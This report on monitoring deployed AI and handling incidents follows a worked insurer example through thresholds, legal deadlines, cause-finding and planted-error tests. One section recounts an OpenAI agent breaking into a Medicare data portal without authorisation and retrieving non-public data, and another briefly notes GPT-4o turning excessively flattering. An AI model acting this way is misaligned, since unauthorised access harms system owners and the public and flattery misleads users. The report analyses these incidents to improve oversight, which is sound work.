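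Staff should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs the system. Blocking access leaves the system unchanged, but reinstalling it or returning to an earlier version may erase the settings that caused the fault. The insurer suspends automatic deletion, copies the logs since August to a separate store, and records who stopped the system and when. It also asks the supplier to keep both the old and faulty versions available, because neither company could test an explanation later without the faulty one.

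### Telling the supplier and the people affected

The contracts manager writes to the supplier the same afternoon and asks for confirmation that a person has read the message. The report includes the version, the settings, the dates and six examples with invented names in place of real ones. The manager also asks what changed on 7 September and whether other customers have reported wrong dates.

Telling customers is harder, because the insurer doesn't yet know which of them it has underpaid. An Australian case shows how long this can take if an organisation waits for certainty. According to an AI Incident Database entry, data on applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales was uploaded to ChatGPT in March 2025, and the responsible authority disclosed this publicly in October. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* quotes the authority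 as saying that it was reviewing every row and wanted the right information to contact each person accurately.

Accuracy is a good reason to delay individual letters, since a letter to the wrong person can reveal private information, but not to delay a general notice. The insurer could announce within a few days that it is rechecking claims from three particular weeks, explain how to ask for a faster review, and write to affected customers as it identifies them. It should start with customers whose refused claims have left them unable to repair their homes.

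### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the federal government was not told until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out by date the emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which show what happened during the delay.

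OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the team emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

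The known damage was small. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But according to OpenAI, the weakness let an outsider make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI did not warn Services Australia until 83 days after the breach, and anyone else who found the weakness during that time could have used it. OpenAI's security team had the incident on record for the last 29 of those days.

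Late notice also caused problems for OpenAI. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better. Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that the company also acknowledged it should have done more to notify the government promptly. The government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. It plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents.

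OpenAI could have telephoned, and Services Australia could have had someone read its security inbox every few hours. An organisation that uses AI may have to send such a notice or receive one, so its incident record should have separate dates for when the fault began, when it was discovered, when the first notice was sent, and when someone with authority read it. A record with only start and end dates would not show which step took a month.

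### Legal deadlines

The deadlines in law are mostly short, and most of them apply to developers and providers.

| Law | Who reports | Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | A death | 10 days |
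| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU and UK data protection law | The organisation responsible for the data | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |

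The AI Act's time limits for reporting incidents are maximums. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A hospital that spends ten days discussing a patient's injury before it calls the provider may use up most of the provider's time to report. The hospital should record when its staff first knew of the incident.

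The European Commission's draft guidance lets a provider send an incomplete first report and add to it later, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. If the provider doesn't answer the deployer within 24 hours, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A deployer of a high-risk system should have the reporting form ready, because a provider might well be slow to reply over a holiday weekend.

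Financial companies in the EU report major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they must file an additional report under the AI Act only for AI incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals.

The AI Act's reporting deadlines would probably not apply to the insurer's summaries, and authorities can enforce little before December 2027. The compliance manager should still check whether other rules, including data protection and insurance regulation, require a report, and note the answer in the record. If a summary had disclosed one customer's medical history to another, the insurer might have had 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

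### Finding the cause

A useful explanation of an incident identifies something that people can change, which "the AI made a mistake" does not. Ezell and colleagues borrow a better approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the immediate error to the conditions that made it likely. They distinguish three kinds of cause for incidents involving AI agents. *System factors* come from development and design, such as the training data, the standing instructions, or the software that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* come from the task and its surroundings, such as an unclear request or a tool that stops responding. *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent interprets information, makes decisions or carries them out, and they are the causes closest to the incident.

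An insurer's AI agent might pay the same claim twice because the bank's system timed out before confirming the first payment and the agent assumed the payment had failed. The agent's misinterpretation is the cognitive error, the timeout is a contextual factor, and the missing check for an existing payment is a system factor. The bank could fix the timeout, and the supplier or the insurer could add the check, sooner than anyone could expect a model that never misinterprets a timeout. To test this explanation, investigators need the agent's activity log, the bank's error messages and the supplier's documentation, and no single organisation has all three.

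Sometimes nobody can confirm the hypotheses that the framework produces. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, even OpenAI found the cause hard to identify. It suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination. An insurer should be allowed to record "cause unknown", as long as it also records what it tried.

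In the insurer's case, the team starts with the 24 faulty summaries from the three samples. In 13 of them, the model gave the date the customer reported the loss as the date it happened. The team runs those 13 files through the old and new versions five times each, because results can vary by chance from run to run. The new version makes the mistake in most runs and the old one in almost none. The supplier then confirms that it rewrote its standing instructions to produce shorter summaries.

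The incident also had a cause inside the insurer. The supplier had sent notice of the change on 4 September to the contracts manager, who was on holiday, and nobody else saw it. If someone had seen it in time, they would have run the fixed set of old claims through the new version before staff relied on it. Investigators who look only at the technology will miss this kind of failure. The insurer now has such notices sent to a shared inbox and requires a test after each one.

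### Correcting past decisions and closing the incident

By 28 September the insurer has 30,000 summaries from the faulty version. At a 4% error rate, about 1,200 contain a material error, 600 more than expected at the baseline rate. This excess measures the effect of the update and is the figure to discuss with the supplier. The insurer owes a correction to every customer among the 1,200 for whom the error changed the decision, because a customer with the wrong payment has lost the same amount whichever version was responsible.

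Rereading all 30,000 files would take 5,000 hours. An underpaid customer must have received less than they asked for, so the insurer uses its logs to select every claim from those weeks that it refused or paid below the amount on the customer's own form. It can't use the amount in the summary, which may be wrong. This leaves 4,500 claims, or 750 hours of reading, which four people can finish in under six weeks. A smaller firm could start with refusals and the largest shortfalls.

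If one faulty summary in ten leads to an underpayment, as in the earlier example, the search should find about 120 underpaid customers. Finding only fifteen would suggest that the reviewers were missing errors, or that handlers had caught more of them than the insurer assumed.

Meanwhile the supplier makes the old version available again. A fresh sample of 200 summaries contains three material errors, and from Friday 2 October the head of claims lets staff use the summaries, but the incident stays open. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the European Commission's draft form does not define "end date", which could mean when the system was fixed or when the harm was put right. In this case the two dates are six weeks apart. The risk officer closes the incident only when the underpaid customers have their money, the supplier has answered, and each change to the insurer's procedures has an owner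 and a date.

### A report that can change as the facts come in

People often delay a report because they can't yet fill in much of it. In the template Sidhu and colleagues propose, the reporter marks each date, and figures such as the number of people affected, as *known*, *estimated* or *unknown*. Each report also carries a label (initial, follow-up or final) and an incident number that links it to the others in the series. The first report can then go out on the first day with several unknowns, and readers can later see how the estimates changed.

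The template also has the reporter describe what the system did before suggesting why. A statement such as "The summary gave 14 September as the date of loss, and the claim form gives 3 September" remains true even if the first theory about the cause is wrong. Other fields compare the system's intended use with its actual use, which would show if staff had started using a meeting assistant to write refusal letters. The list of possible causes includes user behaviour and gaps in governance as well as faults in the data or model.

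Sidhu and colleagues designed the template for reports to an outside body and describe no trial of it, so an organisation should expect to adapt it. The insurer assigns its own incident number and adds fields for notices and corrections. A shortened version of its record might read:

| Field | Initial report, 28 September | Follow-up, 5 October | Final report, 13 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the fault | 7 September, estimated from the version number in the log | 7 September, known | Unchanged |
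| Detection | 28 September, known | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| System back to normal | Unknown | 2 October, known | Unchanged |
| What the system did | 11 of 200 summaries in the latest sample contained a material error, and 24 of 600 since 7 September | 13 of the 24 gave the reporting date as the date of loss | Unchanged |
| Summaries in the period | 30,000, known | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Summaries with a material error | 1,200, estimated (plausible range 800 to 1,800) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
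| Errors above the baseline | 600, estimated | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Customers underpaid | Unknown | 120, estimated | 112, known |
| Amount underpaid | Unknown | £48,000, estimated | £45,900, known |
| Suspected causes | Unknown | Supplier's new standing instructions | New instructions, confirmed by reruns; the insurer missed the notice |
| Notices | Supplier told at 15:40, reply at 17:05 | General notice to customers on 1 October | Letters to all 112 customers by 6 November |
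| Corrections | None yet | Review of 4,500 claims under way | All 112 customers paid |
| Changes to procedures | None yet | Shared inbox for suppliers' notices | Fixed test before any new version goes live |

The number of faulty summaries is still an estimate in the final report because the insurer never reread the other 25,500 claims. Marking it "known" would be less honest, although the report would look more complete. The insurer was nearly certain of the start date within hours because the log contained version numbers. Without them, it would have had to consider whether the fault began before 7 September and might have reread several more weeks of claims.

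## Which kinds of guidance would close the gaps

By November the insurer has written its own thresholds, supplier questions, shutdown drill and incident record. Most of that work would be much the same at any other insurer. Attendees at the NIST workshops repeatedly asked for someone to do it once for everybody, and one, quoted by Rao and colleagues, complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". But a single document could not meet every need, because some firms need a procedure for staff who freeze when an alarm goes off, and others need a better contract with a supplier that changes the model without notice.

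| What goes wrong | Guidance that would help | Who could write it | Who could use it | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff don't know what to do after an alarm | Step-by-step procedure | The organisation, from a regulator's outline | Reviewers and managers on call | Too few people to carry it out |
| Plans and records leave out important facts | Template | A standards body or regulator | System owners and auditors | Careless or invented answers |
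| Nobody agrees on what counts as an error | Worked example for one sector | A professional body or trade association | Organisations that do the same work | Unusual uses |
| The threshold is blank | Method for choosing one | Statisticians working with a regulator | Anyone who can count errors in a sample | Disagreement about how much harm is acceptable |
| The supplier withholds information | Standard contract terms | Governments and other large buyers | Anyone about to sign or renew | A supplier that refuses them |
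| Each organisation sees only its own faults | Shared incident records | A sector registry or safety body | Members, suppliers and researchers | Faults that nobody noticed |
| Nobody knows if the instructions work | Exercises | A trade association or safety specialists | Reviewers, IT staff and managers | Faults unlike the ones rehearsed |

### Procedures, templates and worked examples

Teams that keep large online services running write *runbooks*, short guides prepared before anything goes wrong. According to *AI Application Operations* (2026), a runbook specifies who is responsible for the response, how to assess the problem, and how to fall back or return to an earlier version. Staff then log each response and the signal that prompted it. The insurer's Monday instruction would be a runbook if it also specified who rereads the nine faulty files and how long to wait for the head of claims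 before calling the deputy.

Guidance tends to neglect this part. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* cites a review of 25 frameworks for clinical AI, which found that they covered planning more often than later action. Yet monitoring seems to depend on that later action to be useful. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on clinical AI after launch, found that monitoring was easier to act on when organisations had linked it to corrective steps and had people who could interpret the signals. One-page guidance should probably start with how to respond to an alarm and work backwards to the check.

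Filling in a template is quicker than writing a procedure, but it can also be done with little thought. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for human oversight of AI, which researchers drafted at a seminar and refined in several case studies. Users document who oversees a system and how, and assess whether the arrangement is feasible. An overworked manager could still write only "the claims team reviews outputs". Open questions make it harder to get by with such a superficial answer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives outside assessors a list of interview questions, including "Can you describe how you are monitoring the performance of the model?", with a follow-up about the metrics. Someone who has never seen a sample of the system's outputs will struggle to answer these in detail.

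*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete worked example, a three-part framework in use at Stanford Health Care. *System integrity* covers whether the software runs and whether changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT have disrupted it. *Performance* covers whether it stays accurate as medical practice changes, and *impact* covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan specifies the metrics, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person does. Few official texts cover so many of these points together.

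Other hospitals could copy Stanford's plans but should be wary of copying its limits, because their patients and staff differ. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a way of choosing measures that they could also copy. Staff searched the research literature for measures that others had tried, used a quick consensus process to select a feasible first set, and piloted it on an AI scribe. Professional bodies can spread such examples to people who would never read a research paper. The American Medical Association already has a toolkit with five monitoring steps.

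### A method for setting the threshold

Some guides give numerical thresholds. The *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy*, written for small and medium-sized organisations, suggests an alert when the population stability index exceeds 0.25, or when accuracy differs between patient groups by more than 10%. These are only examples, and a small organisation would be unwise to adopt the second unchanged, because small samples can produce a gap that large by chance. If a clinic checks twenty letters for each of two groups, and its tool is right 90% of the time for both, the measured gap will exceed ten percentage points in nearly one review in five.

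A method would be more useful than a number, and it could fit on a card. The organisation multiplies its baseline error rate by the number of outputs it checks, which gives the number of errors to expect. It then looks up the alarm:

| Errors expected in the sample | Alert at | Chance of an alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm if the error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
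| 2 | 6 | 2% | 21% |
| 4 | 9 | 2% | 41% |
| 8 | 15 | 2% | 63% |

These figures come from the same Poisson formula that the insurer used. Every row gives about one false alarm in fifty checks, but the last column shows that small samples often miss a real increase. An organisation that expects one error and alerts at four will miss a doubling of the error rate in about six checks out of seven. A guide could print several such cards, for readers who would accept more false alarms in return for earlier warning.

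The card doesn't show whether the baseline is acceptable or whether the alarm would have helped in practice. *Governing Patient-Facing AI-Generated Video in Digital Health* suggests testing thresholds against past incidents and in pilots. For the insurer, that means checking a year of past Monday results to see when each candidate threshold would have triggered the alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a fall in performance, so that an organisation does not mistake a change caused by a storm, for example, for a fault in the system. It also cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment, so most hospitals cannot simply use their supplier's plan.

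### Supplier terms and shared records

Governments are well placed to write contract terms because suppliers want their business. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* come in a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for other AI, with a commentary on how to adapt them. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains that they are non-binding templates for public organisations. A private company could still use them as a starting point but should have a lawyer read them first, since the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) warn that they are a working document and that users bear full responsibility.

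The United States has proposed a mandatory contract clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, published a first draft in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the law firm Venable (2026) describes the revision GSA proposed in June. According to PubKGroup's summary, the proposal requires notice of an incident within 72 hours and makes contractors pass relevant duties on to their subcontractors. Passing on these duties would help with faults that begin two or three companies away from the customer. But the proposal exempts AI embedded in commercial products and incidental uses of a language model, so an agency whose email software starts drafting replies might get no notice.

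Small customers can't impose such terms, but they can ask a supplier for the terms it already gives the government, which at least makes a refusal harder to explain.

Shared records are further along in medicine than elsewhere. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how Duke Health added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reporting system. When someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. Dashboards show how often problems occur for each tool and location, adjusted for volume. Without this adjustment, a hospital with twelve reports from 40,000 notes would look worse than a clinic with three reports from 2,000, even though the hospital's rate is lower.

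Duke's flag works within one health system, while the American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from many participating organisations and reports back to each of them. According to Joyce and colleagues, the registry can reveal broad trends faster than any one member could find them. Insurers could build something similar for claim summaries once they agreed on what to count. But a registry can't make up for members' failure to detect problems. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients seldom see the AI tools used in their care, so they are unlikely to mention one when they report a problem. An underpaid policyholder would seldom see the insurer's AI tool either, and so would be unlikely to mention it in a complaint.

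### Twenty guidelines under five principles

The twenty guidelines from Sidhu and colleagues, grouped under five principles, are among the most detailed that apply to any kind of AI system. Some leave the reader much more to work out than others.

| Principle | What an organisation can use immediately | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Monitor from launch until retirement, and review the plan after a new model, a new use or a new sign of risk | The target for time to detection, and how closely to watch each level of risk |
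| Calibrated | Recheck thresholds after every major change, and log the decision | How many false alarms and missed faults to tolerate |
| Traceable | A list of the inputs, outputs, versions, settings and changes to record | How long to keep them, and how to obtain the supplier's part |
| Impact-inclusive | Record how many people a fault affected, how often, for how long and how badly | A scale for severity |
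| Privacy-preserving | Specify the purpose of each record, collect only what it requires, and document where the data goes | Which legal basis applies, and what an investigation will turn out to need |

One of the best guidelines lets an organisation merge duplicate alerts and filter out noise to reduce its staff's workload, provided that it can audit the filter and the filter never hides a severe alert or a new type of anomaly. The insurer could give this guideline to its IT department unchanged. For example, if a filter removed every alert about dates because most had been false, the department would have to let through alerts about dates that determine whether a policy was in force.

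Two of the measurements are hard to make accurately. The guidelines tell organisations to record false negatives, meaning faults that raised no alert, but an organisation can't record faults it hasn't noticed. It has to estimate the number by reading outputs that raised no alert or by planting errors. The average time to detection is also unreliable, because it leaves out faults that haven't been found. If a company finds ten faults after two days each but misses an eleventh that has been running for a year, its average is two days. If it improved its monitoring and found the eleventh, its average would get worse. The guidelines also say an organisation should set rules for what happens when it misses its target, such as calling in an external auditor, but an average that leaves out undetected faults could meet the target and never trigger those rules.

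The principles also conflict, as Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge. The insurer has already met two of these conflicts, between early warning and false alarms and between detailed logs and privacy. Impact and privacy also conflict. To check whether its summaries are worse for customers with a particular illness, the insurer needs health data, which under the guidelines it should avoid using unless essential. Raising a threshold to reduce noise may also discard the weak early signals that would later show when harm began. This conflict is easier to resolve, because the insurer can silence the alert but keep the record.

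The paper is inconsistent about consent. Its privacy principle requires either users' informed consent or rigorous anonymisation, but the guideline that puts this principle into practice also accepts other legal grounds, such as contractual necessity or a regulatory duty. An insurer that followed the stricter wording might have to delete the names it needs to repay people, so it is better to follow the guideline, with a lawyer's advice. Sidhu and colleagues offer all of this as a starting point, which seems about right.

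### CSET's reference guide

Crichton and colleagues wrote their much larger guide at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET had already condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents into 258. The guide turns those into 238 steps, with 817 detailed recommendations and links to 1,225 further resources. Eighteen of the steps concern monitoring, ranging from watching who enters the building to measuring a system's effects on society.

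The guide covers who should be involved better than the twenty guidelines do. For example, it assigns the monitoring of model performance to the product team and of fairness to the trust and safety team, though many small companies have neither team. It also covers purchasing and staff training, which Sidhu and colleagues mostly omit. But it is no more specific about thresholds. It tells the product team to develop a baseline and "monitor for substantial deviations", without defining "substantial". The links may help, but many lead to academic papers, and a claims manager would need time and some training to judge them.

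The insurer could use CSET's guide as an index of methods and the twenty guidelines to check that its logs and incident records are complete, but neither would have led it to the Monday check. Crichton and colleagues concede that their guide is still one-size-fits-all, and CSET plans further work on particular sectors and uses. That work would probably help deployers more than another few hundred general steps.

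### Objections to common guidance

Common guidance can cover methods such as drawing a random sample or planting an error, which work the same way everywhere. Uses differ so much that some practitioners doubt common guidance can work, and this variation is a good argument against common definitions and thresholds. General-purpose chat tools are harder to cover because staff may use one tool for a hundred tasks. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team deploying such a tool define the range of permitted uses and assess the tool across that range. If the range is too wide to assess, it is also too wide to monitor, and the organisation should narrow it.

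Guidance also goes out of date. Crichton and colleagues finished collecting their resources in late 2025 and describe the result as a snapshot, although they argue that AI systems are still software and that many established practices will continue to apply. Laws change too. The EU's model clauses, first published in September 2023, were updated in 2025 to fit the AI Act, which the EU then amended in 2026. It would therefore be sensible to put the sampling method in the main text and anything about a particular law or product in an annex with an expiry date.

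A more worrying objection is that checklists reward paperwork. Attendees at the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If a regulator ranked insurers by the number of errors in their Monday samples, reviewers would soon find fewer errors. Attendees also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. An auditor can be satisfied by a dashboard of response times while nobody opens a claim file. Guidance can reduce both problems by having organisations assessed on whether they find faults that someone else has planted. It can't remove them, because reviewers who know when the test is coming will read more carefully that week.

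Monitoring also takes staff time and money, which is hardest on small organisations. *Hidden labor* treats monitoring as a recurring service that needs staff, and warns that calling it IT overhead can obscure whether those staff have time for it without neglecting other work. Keyes and colleagues likewise list effort and cost among the obstacles for health systems with limited resources. Some existing models are too big for small organisations. At Bryan Health, an American health system, a central group decides which proposed AI tools need a full review, which involves sixty questions, twelve from each of five specialist groups. A practice with four staff needs a process it can complete in an afternoon.

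### A minimum version for a small organisation

Even large hospitals began with very little. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, an informatics chief at a major academic medical centre recalled that about five years earlier nobody there was monitoring anything, so they started by checking once a year. That was better than nothing, but a fault that began the week after the check could have run for a year. A dental practice that uses AI to draft sixty letters a week could do much better without a specialist:

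> The practice manager keeps one page that lists each AI tool, what staff may use it for and how to switch it off. The dentist reads every letter before signing it. Each Friday a colleague who did not prepare that week's letters picks ten of them at random and compares them with the patients' records. Anyone who finds an error that could injure a patient, such as a missing allergy, stops the tool at once. If staff find three other material errors in four weeks of checks, the manager stops the tool, contacts the supplier and has staff recheck all the letters from those weeks. Once a month the manager runs twenty old cases through the tool and compares the results with the approved letters. Staff write down every error, with the date and the tool's version if they can see it.

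At five minutes a letter, plus an hour for the old cases, this takes a little over four hours a month. If 2% of letters contain a material error, the practice will have a false alarm roughly once every two years. If a bad update raises the rate to 10%, the chance of an alarm within four weeks is about three in four. A rise from 2% to 4% has only about a one-in-five chance of triggering the alarm in any four-week period, so the practice will be slow to notice a gradual decline. In the meantime, the dentist has to catch those errors when reading the letters.

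If the practice can't spare four hours a month, it could share the checking with a neighbouring practice, or use the tool only for letters without clinical information. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to provide technical support for health systems with fewer resources, and warn of an "AI divide" if they don't.

### Testing whether guidance works

A guide can be clear, complete and popular without helping anyone find a fault. The easiest way to test whether it helps is the planted-error exercise. The insurer already slips ten faulty summaries into each month's reading, or twenty over two months. If reviewers found twelve of those twenty, their observed detection rate would be 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78% (95% Wilson interval). If they found 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 69%.

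This limits what the insurer can conclude about a new guide. If reviewers find twelve of twenty planted errors before they receive the guide and sixteen of twenty afterwards, the improvement could easily be luck. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 80%, the insurer would need about eighty planted errors before introducing the guide and eighty more afterwards.

The types of error the insurer plants matter as much as the number. Reviewers catch a wrong digit far more often than a mistake that takes knowledge of the rules to spot, so an exercise full of wrong digits would overstate how well they catch errors. The insurer should also plant omissions and misread policy terms, and report a separate detection rate for each type. It needs a list of every planted summary, and someone to remove them all before a handler can act on one. *From model failure to system harm*,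 a paper on healthcare AI safety, recommends testing how people respond when AI advice is wrong and when the organisers deliberately withhold it. The insurer could run the second test by removing a summary and checking whether the handler can still decide the claim from the file.

A shutdown drill tests the other half of the guidance. It should time each step separately, because a single total doesn't show where the delay is. Suppose the alarm goes off at 10:00, the manager orders a halt at 10:20, and IT removes access at 10:40. IT has met its thirty-minute target, but if handlers go on using summaries they had already printed or saved until 13:00, it took three hours to stop the harm. The next drill should be held when the usual manager is away, to test the deputy as well.

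Neither exercise can show that the guide caused an improvement. Reviewers may have become more experienced, or the supplier may have made errors easier to spot. To rule out these explanations, a trade association could recruit forty claims offices and give the guide to twenty of them, chosen at random. The others would keep their existing instructions and receive the guide six months later. Every office would then face the same planted errors and drill. The association should compare detection rates, false alarms, shutdown times and staff hours. It shouldn't judge the guide by the number of incidents reported, because offices that look harder will report more.

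Reviewers within each of the forty offices share habits and training, so their results aren't independent. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of planted errors in each office and ρ measures how alike the results within an office are. With twenty errors per office and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 400 errors in each group provide about as much information as 138 independent ones. The trial could then reliably detect a rise of about 16 percentage points in the detection rate. Adding offices would help more than planting more errors in each. The association should also apply early for permission to run the trial. One attendee at the NIST workshops complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even studies exempt from the rules on human research subjects.

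One web search found no trials of monitoring guidance, but it could have missed some. Stanford's experience shows that a large hospital can put a detailed framework into practice, but without a comparison group, it's unclear how many more faults the hospital finds by using the framework.
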